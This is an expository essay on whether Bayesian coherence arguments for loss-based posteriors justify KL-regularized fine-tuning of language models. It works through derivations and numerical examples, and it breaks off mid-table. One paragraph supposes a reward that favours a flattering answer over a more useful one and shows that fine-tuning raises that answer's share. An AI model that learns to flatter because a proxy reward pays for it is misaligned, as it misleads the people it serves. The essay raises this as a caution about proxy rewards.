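# Loss-based Bayesian coherence as a justification for KL-regularized policies

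## Posteriors built from losses and policies trained with a KL penalty

Bayesian inference uses data to turn a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about an unknown quantity, into a posterior, which expresses the revised beliefs. The update usually relies on a likelihood, a model that gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. Some statisticians now hold that a loss function, which only measures how badly a candidate value fits the data, can replace the likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* that the posterior must then be proportional to the prior times the exponential of the negative loss.

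Developers of language models also reach a formula of this form. After training a model to predict text, they commonly fine-tune it to maximize a score for its responses, called the reward, minus a penalty that grows as its distribution of responses moves away from the starting one. The best distribution under this trade-off is the starting one times an exponential of the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore calls such fine-tuning "essentially a Bayesian inference problem". If this is right, the statisticians' argument for their posterior might also justify the fine-tuned model, and the reward might count as evidence on which the model is conditioned, but the similarity of the formulas alone does not establish either claim.

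### Learning a median without a model of the data

Suppose that a hospital wants to know the median time, in minutes, that patients wait at its front desk. A conventional Bayesian analysis needs a likelihood, and so the statistician must first pick a family of distributions for waiting times, with a density f(x; θ) for an observation x given the parameter θ. Bayes' rule then reads

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · f(x; θ)

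where "∝" means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". This is a good deal of modelling for the sake of one number. It is also risky, since a wrong family can make inferences about the quantity of interest arbitrarily poor, as Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, point out.

The median has another description, however. It is the value θ for which the average of |θ − x| over the whole population is smallest. The loss l(θ, x) = |θ − x| therefore ties each observation to the median and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The general Bayesian update of Bissiri and colleagues puts this loss where the log-likelihood used to be, with the opposite sign:

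posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−w · l(θ, x))

The losses from several observations are summed. The number w > 0 is the loss weight, which other papers call the learning rate η. If the loss is −log f(x; θ) and w = 1, the exponential equals f(x; θ) and the update is Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose the candidates for the median are 2, 4 and 6 minutes, with equal prior probability, and three patients wait 3, 4 and 11 minutes. The summed losses are 12, 8 and 10. With w = 1, the posterior probabilities are 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117. If the last patient had waited 100 minutes instead of 11, every sum would have grown by 89 and the posterior would not have changed, as one expects of a median.

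The weight w is harder to choose. Recording the times in seconds multiplies every loss by 60. The median is still the same length of time, but with w = 1 the update now puts almost all the probability on four minutes. With w = 0.5 in the original units, the posterior is much flatter: 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. A likelihood has a fixed scale because probabilities must add up to one, but a loss does not, so the statistician has to choose w on other grounds. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to choose it and decline to recommend one over the others.

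The median is a slightly favorable example for the loss-based approach. Up to a constant, |θ − x| is the negative log-density of the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak, so a conventional Bayesian who believed in that model would get the same posterior when w = 1. (Martin and Syring make the corresponding remark about other quantiles and the asymmetric Laplace distribution.) Unlike that Bayesian, someone who uses the loss doesn't claim that waiting times follow a Laplace distribution.

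### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems using rewards, this distribution is called a policy, written π, and the responses are the possible actions. The reward function r gives each response a number r(y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers obtain r by fitting a model to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes r by checking the answer. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the standard objective is the same in both cases and only the source of r differs.

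Developers who maximized only expected reward would be aiming for a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite reports of less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to code generation. They argue that collapse would be a problem even if r captured human preferences perfectly, because one would not want a model that only ever produced the single best text.

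The usual remedy is to penalize departures from the reference policy π0, the distribution that fine-tuning starts from. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive when they differ, and infinite when π gives some probability to a response that π0 rules out. The objective is then

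J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π0)

and the temperature β > 0 sets how much extra reward must pay for a given departure from π0.

This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log( π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Now let Z be the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define a new policy

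π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the normalizing constant: dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The numerator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(y), and because the π(y) themselves add up to one, log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum and β log Z is the best attainable value. Fan derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. The identity also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both state. The optimal policy π* has the Gibbs form, meaning that it is a baseline times an exponential of a score.

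Take three possible responses, A, B and C, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, so Z = 2.154, and division by Z gives

π* = (0.279, 0.379, 0.343)

after rounding. The best value of the objective is log 2.154, or 0.768. Keeping the reference policy costs no penalty but earns an expected reward of only 0.5, so J is 0.5. Always answering C earns the full reward of 2 and pays a penalty of log 10, about 2.303, which brings J down to −0.303. The optimum lies between them: it earns 1.064 and pays 0.297.

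The temperature β controls how far the policy moves from the reference. At β = 2 the optimum is (0.439, 0.362, 0.199), which is still fairly close to the reference, and at β = 0.5 it is (0.072, 0.268, 0.660). As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1. Adding 5 to all three rewards would change Z but not π*, which depends only on the differences between rewards. A fourth response with zero probability under π0 would keep zero probability whatever its reward.

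Nobody computes π* this way for a real model, because Z would be a sum over every possible text. Developers instead train the model towards π*, often with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this algorithm as one approximate optimizer of the objective and contrasts it with direct preference optimization, which uses the closed form of π* to avoid needing a separate reward model. Fan cautions that practical algorithms optimize surrogate objectives and may not reach π*. A model can therefore go wrong because π* was a poor target or because training missed it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish these two failures, and arguments about coherence concern the first.

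### The two settings side by side

Bissiri and colleagues also present their posterior as the solution of an optimization problem. With the loss weight w written out, it is the distribution over θ that minimizes w times the expected loss, plus the KL divergence from the prior. Replacing the loss with −r and w with 1/β, then multiplying the objective by −β, gives J. The same derivation solves both problems, and their parts correspond as follows.

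| | Updating a belief from a loss | Fine-tuning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the probabilities are over | parameter θ | response y |
| Starting distribution | prior | reference policy π0 |
| Measure of badness | loss l(θ, x) | negative reward, −r(y) |
| Weight on that measure | w | 1/β |
| Result | prior · exp(−w · loss), normalized | π0 · exp(r/β), normalized |
| Data | observations x | ? |

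The last cell is hard to fill. In the hospital example, the waiting times were observed, and the loss compared each candidate median with them. The reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, without using any observation about the response. One could fill the cell with the prompt, the human choices behind the reward model, or, following Korbak and colleagues, the event that the output is "optimal". The choice doesn't affect the algebra, which works even if the cell is empty.

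Statisticians and learning theorists had the exponential, or Gibbs, form before anyone derived it from coherence. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, obtained Bayes' rule by minimizing the difference between the information that goes into an update and the information that comes out, though for likelihoods and not for losses in general. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of predictors drawn at random from a distribution, and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains that the Gibbs form minimizes a standard PAC-Bayes bound. For policies, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and describes its appearance in language-model research as largely a rediscovery.

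Several arguments lead to the same formula, so the formula alone is little evidence of which argument was used to derive it. A bound on prediction error supports the Gibbs form as a way to keep error low, but Bissiri and colleagues insist that such a bound does not make the result a legitimate update of beliefs. Likewise, finding the formula in fine-tuning does not by itself show that the policy is such an update.

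### Three senses of "justified"

Saying that the coherence argument justifies π* could mean that the exponential form is the only consistent one, that the policy is a rational belief, or that the policy is good to deploy. These are separate claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The consistency claim concerns the rule that turns π0 and r into a new policy. Bissiri and colleagues prove that for beliefs, given some further assumptions, only the exponential rule is sequentially coherent, meaning that updating on two losses in turn gives the same result as updating once on their sum. If the proof carries over to policies, anyone who starts with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), accepts the rewards (0, 1, 2) and has settled on β = 1 is committed to (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). The proof would not give them a reason to accept those rewards or that temperature. Martin and Syring observe that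 every positive learning rate yields a coherent update, so consistency gives no grounds for choosing between the policies for β = 0.5 and β = 2.

If π* is a belief, its numbers must be probabilities of something. In the hospital example, 0.867 is the probability that the median wait is four minutes, assuming it is one of the three candidates. It is much less clear what has probability 0.343 when a model answers C about a third of the time. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish belief posteriors, which are conditional probabilities derived from a joint model of data and unknowns, from decision posteriors, which are distributions over actions that someone chooses because they are optimal under stated preferences. They write that both can be coherent, "but in different senses", and that the baseline of a decision posterior may just encode default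 behaviour. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) likewise lists as a separate assumption that a KL-regularized optimum is a genuine posterior, and the derivation of π* above did not need that assumption.

Whether the policy is good to deploy depends on what the reward measures. Suppose that C scores 2 because it flatters the reader, and that B would serve the reader better. The reward is then a proxy for what the designers care about, and π* raises the share of the flattering answer from 10% to 34% while keeping its exponential form. In statistics, Martin and Syring grant that the loss-based posterior is a coherent update but do not find this alone to be "compelling justification" for using it. They also want proof that its inferences are reliable over repeated samples. The counterpart for a language model would be evidence about how well its responses meet the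 standard that the reward was meant to represent.

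## The proof that coherent updating requires the exponential form

The consistency claim depends on a uniqueness result. Of all the rules that turn a prior and a loss into a posterior, only the exponential one meets certain requirements. Bissiri and colleagues prove this in two ways. In one, they treat the posterior as the solution to an optimization problem and derive the penalty it must contain. In the other, they work directly with the update rule. Both proofs use sequential coherence, but they also depend heavily on other assumptions that get less attention.

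### The argument in its simplest form

Suppose a statistician updates by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by a positive function f of its loss, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one. The exponential exp(−loss) is one possible f. Another is 1/(1 + loss), which also favors candidates with small losses and may look just as reasonable.

In the hospital example, the patients waited 3, 4 and 11 minutes, and the candidate medians of 2, 4 and 6 minutes had total losses of 12, 8 and 10. Applying 1/(1 + loss) once to these totals gives posterior probabilities of 0.276, 0.398 and 0.326. Applying it after each patient gives 0.179, 0.672 and 0.149. Both calculations use the same prior, patients and loss, but a median of six minutes is more probable than two in the first and less probable in the second.

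It is easy to find the functions f that avoid this. Let a candidate have loss a from one piece of data and loss b from the next. Two updates multiply its prior probability by f(a)·f(b), and a single update on the sum multiplies it by f(a + b). Rescaling removes any factor that all candidates share, so the two posteriors agree if f(a)·f(b) / f(a + b) is the same for every candidate. Since different candidates can have any pair of losses, this ratio must be one constant for all a and b, and setting b = 0 shows that the constant is f(0). With h(a) = f(a)/f(0), the condition becomes

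h(a + b) = h(a) · h(b)

Applying this equation repeatedly gives h(n) = h(1)ⁿ for whole numbers n, and likewise h(q) = h(1)^q for fractions q. If larger losses always mean smaller factors, these values determine h everywhere else, so h(a) = exp(−w·a) for some w > 0.

This argument assumes that the update multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a factor that depends only on that candidate's loss. Many conceivable updates do not have this form, and Bissiri and colleagues do not assume it.

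### Beliefs as the solution of an optimization problem

Bissiri and colleagues treat the reporting of a belief as an action, which can be better or worse. The statistician chooses the distribution ν over θ that minimizes a sum of two terms:

(misfit of ν to the data) + (divergence of ν from the prior π)

Bissiri and colleagues add the terms because the data are a separate piece of information from whatever gave rise to the prior. They add up the losses from several observations for the same reason. In the 2013 preprint of their paper, they call it crucial that the observations provide independent information. If the hospital entered the same patient twice, that patient's loss would count twice, and checking for sequential coherence would not reveal the mistake.

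They measure misfit by the expected loss, Σ ν(θ)·l(θ, x), which they regard as the only possible choice for a distribution that represents beliefs, appealing to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They argue that the solution of a minimization problem can count as a belief because, if ν₁ has a lower expected loss than ν₂ over the whole population, choosing ν₂ to represent beliefs about θ would be incoherent.

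This answer is incomplete. Expected loss is linear in ν, so minimizing it alone would put all the probability on the best value of θ, which nobody knows. Any spread in the posterior comes from the divergence term, so the case for calling the posterior a belief depends heavily on the choice of that term.

The candidates for it are the f-divergences,

D(ν, π) = Σ π(θ) · g( ν(θ) / π(θ) )

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. Taking g(x) = x·log x gives KL(ν‖π), and g(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. An earlier paper, by Bissiri and Walker (2012), *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, motivates this family by general properties of its members, such as information monotonicity: merging several candidates into one never increases the divergence.

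### Why the divergence must be KL

Sequential coherence here requires that minimizing the sum with loss l₁, then minimizing it again with loss l₂ and the first result as the prior, gives the same distribution as minimizing it once with l₁ + l₂. Bissiri and colleagues prove that if this holds for every prior and every choice of losses for which the minimizers exist, then D is a positive constant times the KL divergence.

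The preprint contains a short proof, which assumes that g is differentiable and needs only two candidates. Let p₀ be the prior probability of one candidate, p₁ its probability after the loss l₁, and p₂ its probability after both losses. Let d₁ be the amount by which l₁ is larger for the other candidate, and define d₂ in the same way for l₂. At the minimum, the derivative of the objective is zero, which gives

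g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = d₁

An equation of the same form links p₁ to p₂, with d₂ on the right. By coherence, another links p₀ directly to p₂, with d₁ + d₂ on the right. Adding the equations for the separate steps and comparing the result with the equation for the direct step eliminates the losses:

g′(p₂/p₀) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₀)) = g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) + g′(p₂/p₁) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))

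Suitable losses can bring about any values of p₁ and p₂ strictly between 0 and 1, so the equation must hold for all of them. Now write x for p₁/p₀ and y for p₂/p₁, and let p₀ shrink towards zero while x and y stay fixed. The other candidate's probability approaches 1 at every stage, so its ratios approach 1 as well, and what remains is

g′(xy) = g′(x) + g′(y) − g′(1)

The function g′(x) − g′(1) therefore turns products into sums. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, so g′(x) = k·log x + g′(1). Integrating gives g(x) = k·x·log x plus a multiple of (x − 1). The second term adds nothing to the divergence, because ν and π both sum to one. The constant k must be positive, since otherwise the objective would not have a unique minimum. The divergence is then k times KL, and the objective's minimizer is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss/k), so 1/k is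 the loss weight w.

That KL does satisfy the requirement takes one line to check. In the notation of policies, with β = 1, let π₁ be the optimum for a reward r₁ and the reference π0, with normalizing constant Z₁. For any policy π,

(expected r₂) − KL(π‖π₁) = (expected r₁ + r₂) − KL(π‖π0) − log Z₁

The objective for the second round is the objective for the total reward minus a constant, so both have the same optimum.

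Bissiri and Walker had already proved the theorem without assuming, as the shorter proof does, that g is differentiable. This is much harder because a convex function can have corners, where the equations above become pairs of inequalities between left and right derivatives. Bissiri and Walker first show that a coherent update never moves a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1. They then combine the inequalities for steps close to x = 1 and y = 1 to show that g has no corners, and arrive at the same equation for g′. Both proofs require coherence for every loss, which Bissiri and Walker stress because the information that arrives could give rise to any loss.

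### A penalty that fails the test

The three responses A, B and C, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2), show what happens with another divergence. Suppose that developers maximize expected reward minus half the chi-squared divergence from the reference. The optimum is then linear in the reward, as Bissiri and Walker derive for losses:

π(y) = π0(y) · (1 + r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. The formula holds as long as every factor is positive. Here r̄ is 0.5, the factors are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the optimal policy is (0.300, 0.450, 0.250).

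Now suppose the developers train in two rounds, using half of each reward in each round and the first round's policy as the reference for the second. The first round, with rewards (0, 0.5, 1), gives (0.450, 0.375, 0.175). The average reward under this reference is 0.3625, and the second round gives (0.287, 0.427, 0.287). C's share is now 29% rather than the 25% from a single round, although the total reward is the same. With the KL penalty, the first round gives (0.439, 0.362, 0.199) and the second gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), which is exactly what a single round gives.

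The chi-squared penalty does not satisfy the proof's equation for g′. Half the chi-squared divergence has g′(x) = x − 1, so the two sides of the equation differ by (x − 1)(y − 1). This is zero only if at least one of the updates leaves the candidate's probability unchanged.

The order of the rewards matters too. Suppose one round gives a reward of 1 to B alone, and another gives a reward of 2 to C alone. C ends up with 0.200 if the round for B comes first and 0.213 if it comes second.

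Larger rewards cause a more drastic failure, which Bissiri and Walker rule out at the start of their proof. Suppose two responses each have reference probability one half, and the first has reward 3 while the second has reward 0. The linear formula would make the second probability negative, and the true optimum sets it to zero. A later round with the rewards reversed cannot undo this, because a response with probability zero in the reference keeps probability zero. If the rounds happen in the opposite order, the first response permanently gets probability zero instead. But each response has a total reward of 3, so a single round with the totals would have left both probabilities at one half.

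The discrepancy depends on the size of the steps. Four rounds with a quarter of the original rewards give (0.282, 0.406, 0.312), and as the rounds become smaller and more numerous the policy approaches (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), the optimum under KL. The reason is that 1 + s is close to exp(s) when s is small, so a long series of tiny linear updates multiplies up to an exponential one. Developers who reset the reference after every small step would therefore end up near the Gibbs form even with a chi-squared penalty. (Whether such a penalty protects against a wrong reward is a different question.)

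### How much of the work coherence does

In the published paper, Bissiri and colleagues add a derivation that mentions no divergence. They consider any rule that produces a posterior from a prior and a loss, and make five assumptions about it:

1. The rule is sequentially coherent.
2. Restricting attention to a subset of the candidates and then updating gives the same result as updating and then restricting.
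3. If some of the candidates have larger losses and the losses of the others stay the same, the candidates with larger losses have a smaller total posterior probability.
4. A loss that is the same for all candidates leaves the prior unchanged.
5. Adding a constant to the loss does not change the posterior.

They prove that for three candidates only the exponential rule satisfies all five. They describe the extension to a countably infinite set of candidates as straightforward, and say that a uniqueness proof for general parameter spaces would need more work. This gap does not affect language models, because the set of finite texts in a finite alphabet is countable.

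The proof uses odds, the ratio of one candidate's probability to another's. By Assumption 5 only differences in loss matter, so for two candidates the posterior odds are some function φ(d, t) of the loss difference d and the prior odds t. Now take three candidates. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, and this must be true both before and after the update. Assumption 2 makes it possible to update each pair on its own, so

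φ(d + e, t·s) = φ(d, t) · φ(e, s)

where d and t belong to the pair A and B, and e and s to the pair B and C. If e = 0, Assumption 4 says that the odds of B against C stay at s. Hence φ(d, t·s) = φ(d, t)·s, which means that the update multiplies the prior odds by a factor u(d) that does not depend on them. Bissiri and colleagues then use sequential coherence to obtain u(d + e) = u(d)·u(e), and Assumption 3 to conclude that u(d) = exp(−w·d).

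That last step does not need to assume coherence. Substituting u(d)·t for φ(d, t) in the displayed equation cancels t and s, leaving u(d + e) = u(d)·u(e). With three or more candidates, Assumptions 2 to 5 already imply the exponential rule, and sequential coherence follows.

Coherence without Assumption 2, by contrast, does not single out the exponential. Consider a rule that adds each candidate's loss to the reciprocal of its probability, then shifts all the reciprocals by a common constant so that the probabilities sum to one. Losses that arrive separately add up in the reciprocals, so the result does not depend on how they are batched. In the running example, with the negative reward as the loss, the rule gives (0.503, 0.377, 0.120) in one round or in two. It also satisfies Assumptions 3, 4 and 5. It minimizes an objective of the required kind, expected loss plus a divergence from the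 prior, but the divergence (the Itakura–Saito divergence) is not an f-divergence.

This rule violates Assumption 2. The odds of B against A change from 0.5 to 0.749 with C available, but to 0.781 if C is removed first. The chi-squared penalty also violates the assumption. With C available, it gives odds of 1.5. Without C, the reference is (2/3, 1/3) and the average reward is 1/3, so the factors for A and B are 2/3 and 5/3. The policy is then (4/9, 5/9), which gives odds of 1.25. The exponential rule gives odds of 1.36 whether or not C is available.

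Bissiri and colleagues call their assumptions minimal, which seems too generous because sequential coherence yields the exponential form only when combined with a restriction on how the candidates may influence one another. This restriction is the limit to f-divergences in the argument from optimization, and Assumption 2 in the direct argument. Assumption 2 is hard to reject for beliefs. Someone who learns that the median is not six minutes has no obvious reason to change the relative probabilities of two and four minutes, and it should not matter whether they learn this before or after the waiting times.

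Both derivations also assume that a prior and a loss are enough to determine what one should believe next. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies to some extent on the idea that such an update must exist. A critic could object that a loss alone contains too little information to determine an update, and that without a model of the data there is no fact about how far beliefs should move. Neither derivation addresses this.

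### Sure losses and changes of plan

Bayesians also use "coherence" for an older requirement, associated with Bruno de Finetti, that a person's betting prices should not give a bookmaker a guaranteed profit. Prices set at a single moment meet this requirement if they follow a probability distribution. The policies from one chi-squared round and from two are both probability distributions, so a person could bet by either at a single moment without giving a bookmaker a guaranteed profit.

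The requirement also restricts how beliefs can change. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.3 to rain together with a late train. Her conditional probability of a late train, given rain, is 0.6. She also announces that if it rains she will raise this probability to 0.8. A bookmaker pays her 60 cents for a bet that pays him one dollar if the train is late. If it does not rain, they cancel the bet and she returns the 60 cents. If it rains, he sells the bet back to her for 80 cents. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if it rains. She considers each trade fair when she makes it, but she loses 15 cents if it rains and 5 cents if it doesn't.

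To exploit her, the bookmaker needed her probability for rain, the event she would learn from. A statistician who updates with a loss and has no model of the data has not stated any probabilities for the data, so the bookmaker cannot construct the bets. For the same reason, the betting argument does not support the loss-based update. If the statistician does have a model, sequential coherence is not enough to protect her. Suppose she believes the likelihood f and uses the loss −log f with w = 0.5. Her updates are sequentially coherent, as they would be for any positive w, but they differ from her conditional probabilities, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference.

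Dynamic consistency, by contrast, requires a person to carry out her earlier plans when the situations they were made for arise. She may plan on Monday to work on Friday and then prefer to rest when Friday comes, even though she updated her beliefs correctly. Her preferences caused the failure, and no condition on her beliefs would have prevented it.

The KL penalty does have a property of this sort. By the identity above, developers who reset the reference after the first round still rank all final policies as the original objective did, whereas under the chi-squared penalty their ranking changes between rounds. But dynamic consistency usually concerns plans for uncertain events, such as what to do if it rains. The theorem does not cover such plans, because it is about losses that arrive one after another and assigns no probabilities to which ones will arrive.

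### What the theorem leaves open

The statistician can choose any prior. Two people who start from different priors and apply the exponential rule to the same losses are both sequentially coherent, however much they disagree.

The loss is almost as unrestricted, since Bissiri and colleagues require only that the normalizing constant be positive and finite. In the hospital example, the absolute loss with w = 1 gave four minutes a probability of 0.867. If the statistician uses the squared loss (θ − x)², the totals for 2, 4 and 6 minutes are 86, 50 and 38, and six minutes gets a probability above 0.9999. Both updates are coherent, but the choice of loss determines which quantity the beliefs are about. The total squared loss is smallest at the mean, which is six minutes for these three patients, and the total absolute loss is smallest at the median.

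A loss does not have to come from ordinary data. Bissiri and Walker consider an expert who says that a parameter is close to zero. Such a remark is hard to model with a probability distribution, but it can be represented by the loss w·θ² and used in the usual update, and the result is the same whether the expert speaks before or after the data arrive. More generally, Bissiri and colleagues point out that once the loss is specified, the update needs no assumption about where the information came from. This broadens the theory and might seem to let it cover reward functions, which use no observations either. But the theorem applies equally to good and bad information, so the update is coherent even if the expert is wrong.

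Finally, the proofs require the same weight w for every update but do not determine its value.

### Giving up sequential coherence

Some statisticians accept the theorem but reject the requirement that updating be coherent. In *Generalized Variational Inference*, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019) choose a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of allowed distributions. They define the posterior as the distribution in that set that minimizes the expected loss plus the divergence. Choosing KL and allowing all distributions gives the update of Bissiri and colleagues. Other choices give posteriors that are not the prior times a factor for each observation, and these are generally not sequentially coherent.

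Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes a prior that deserves to be taken into account and that the modeler can write down, a likelihood that is correct for some value of the parameter, and enough computing power to work with the exact posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are frequently false in large machine-learning models. Each of their three choices relaxes one assumption. The loss replaces a doubtful likelihood, a different divergence changes how a doubtful prior affects the result, and the restricted set keeps the computation feasible. In their view, requiring coherence ties the result to a multiplicative form that imitates conditional probability, even where the assumptions behind conditional probability fail. They also report that their posteriors can predict considerably better than existing methods for Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes,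 two kinds of large probabilistic model.

The point about computing power also applies to users of KL. Suppose a statistician can only represent bell-shaped posteriors and replaces the exact posterior with the best bell curve after every update. The first replacement may discard features of the exact posterior that matter for the next loss, so updating in two steps can give a different result from updating in one, even with the KL penalty. Exact sequential coherence is therefore often unattainable for large models, whichever divergence one uses.

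A defender of the theorem can reply that better predictions are not evidence against the coherence requirement. If a method performs well but its answer depends on how the data were grouped, its users still have to decide which grouping is right, and the performance figures hold only for the grouping the experimenters used. The defender can also reply that a bad prior should be replaced with a better one. This is less convincing, because Knoblauch and colleagues are concerned with cases where nobody knows how to write down a better prior.

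A statistician can avoid the dependence on grouping without using KL by keeping the original prior and all the data, and solving the whole problem again whenever new data arrive. With any divergence, this gives the same answer as processing all the data in a single batch. Sequential coherence constrains only someone who discards the old data and updates from the posterior. Bissiri and colleagues have that person in mind, since by "coherent" they mean that "all relevant information is contained in the posterior probability distribution". But keeping the data does not remove the difficulty completely, because the original prior usually reflects earlier experience, which was also data. With a divergence other than KL, the answer depends on which information the statistician counts as prior and which as data.

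## What changes when the thing updated is a policy

The theorem's algebra works equally well when responses and rewards replace parameters and losses. But Bissiri and colleagues present their premises as requirements on beliefs, and a requirement that is reasonable for a belief may be unreasonable or irrelevant for a choice.

### An unknown parameter and a known reward

The median waiting time is an unknown fact about the hospital's patients, and each new patient provides some information about it. In general, Bissiri and colleagues define the parameter as the value that minimizes expected loss over the population the data come from. With enough data, the posterior should concentrate around that value.

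A response is something the model produces, and there is no population we could sample to learn the true one. In the running example, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, C is known to have the highest reward. The optimal policy (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) still answers A more than a quarter of the time, so it cannot express a belief about which response scores highest. For a real model, the highest-scoring text is usually unknown because nobody can list all the texts, but the formula would give the same policy even if someone had listed them.

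Training draws random samples from the policy itself and uses them to estimate how the policy should change. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025), for example, describes training a small reasoning model on 16 sampled responses for each prompt. Sampling more responses brings training closer to π* but doesn't change π* itself, unlike observing more patients, which changes the posterior.

This difference affects the argument for treating the solution of an optimization problem as a belief. Bissiri and colleagues judge a belief by its expected loss over the whole population. They cannot compute this, so they minimize the loss on the sample plus a KL penalty. A policy's expected reward involves no such unknown, since it depends only on the policy and the reward function. Under their criterion, it would be incoherent in the running example to choose π*, whose average reward is 1.064, over always answering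 C, whose reward is 2. Developers may still have good reasons to keep the penalty, such as wanting varied text or distrusting the reward, but these differ from the statistician's reasons.

RLHF does use data from a population, namely people's choices between responses. A statistician could use these choices to update beliefs about what people prefer, with either a likelihood or a loss, and would get a distribution over possible reward functions. But fine-tuning begins after the developers have settled on one reward function, and π* is a distribution over responses.

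Martin and Syring mention that computer scientists often treat the loss-based posterior as a "randomized estimator", a device for drawing parameter values whose expected loss tends to be small. This reading seems closer to a policy, which draws responses whose reward tends to be high. However, it does not treat the posterior as a belief, and in the statistical version each draw is still judged by its loss over an unknown population.

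### Information that comes without a sample

Bissiri and colleagues call information non-stochastic if it does not belong to any set of outcomes to which someone assigned probabilities in advance. An expert's remark that a parameter is close to zero is one example. A reward function might be another, in which case we would not need to find observations for it.

The fullest treatment is by Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*. In their example, a bookmaker has given each of six horses a probability of winning a race, and then it starts to rain. To use Bayes' rule, the bookmaker would need, for each horse, the probability of rain given that it wins, and would have needed such probabilities for every piece of news that might have arrived. Bissiri and Walker consider this impossible. Under their rule, the bookmaker only has to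 assign each horse a loss given the rain, with higher losses for horses that run badly in the wet, then multiply each probability by exp(−λ · loss) and rescale. They prove that, when the set of outcomes is finite, this is the only rule that satisfies their axioms, which are much like the five assumptions of the 2016 paper. They also state that exp(−λ · loss) need not be the probability of anything.

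This is the statistical case closest to fine-tuning, since it has a finite set of candidates, a score for each, and no data. But it still involves an unknown fact, because one horse will win and the bookmaker doesn't know which.

The example is also ambiguous about what the loss measures, which matters for rewards. Bissiri and Walker describe the loss as what the bookmaker stands to lose, perhaps in money, if a given horse wins, but they also say that it should be higher for horses that the rain affects more. These descriptions can conflict. Suppose that two horses are equally likely to win, and that a rich customer then places a large bet on the first. If this adds 1 to the bookmaker's loss for that horse and λ = 1, the rule lowers the horse's probability from 0.5 to 0.269, although the bet has not made the horse any slower. The axioms allow this because they constrain how losses change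 probabilities, not what makes a loss large. For the update to be sensible as a change of belief, the loss has to measure how implausible an outcome has become. A reward usually measures how desirable a response is. Raising the probability of an outcome because it is desirable is wishful thinking if the probability represents a belief, but there is nothing wrong with choosing an action more often for that reason.

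One can try to avoid this by treating the policy as a belief about some fact, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose that A, B and C are three answers, and that a reliable program gives a reward of 1 to C and 0 to the others. With β = 1, the optimal policy answers C with probability 0.232, but anyone who trusts the program should be certain of C. The rule of Bissiri and Walker gives certainty if the loss of every excluded outcome is infinite, but a reward of 0 or 1 with a fixed temperature is a much weaker signal.

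A better candidate is the response that some skilled writer would give to the prompt. A language model trained to predict text could well supply a prior over such responses. The reward would then work like an expert's remark that the writer tends to give responses of a certain kind, and 0.343 would be the probability that the writer answers C. This reading is consistent and can be checked, since about 34 of a hundred such writers should answer C. But lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the prediction to 66, though nobody has learned anything about writers. There is little reason to expect such predictions to be accurate unless developers choose the reward and β to make them so.

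### When one stage follows another

Sequential coherence assumes that the output of the first stage becomes the starting distribution of the second. This needs no defence for beliefs, because yesterday's posterior is what one believes today. But developers can choose the reference policy, and they can keep penalizing departures from the original policy while training continues from the latest one.

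Suppose that the first stage gives a reward of 1 to B alone and the second gives a reward of 2 to C alone, with β = 1 throughout. The optimal policies are:

| | A | B | C |
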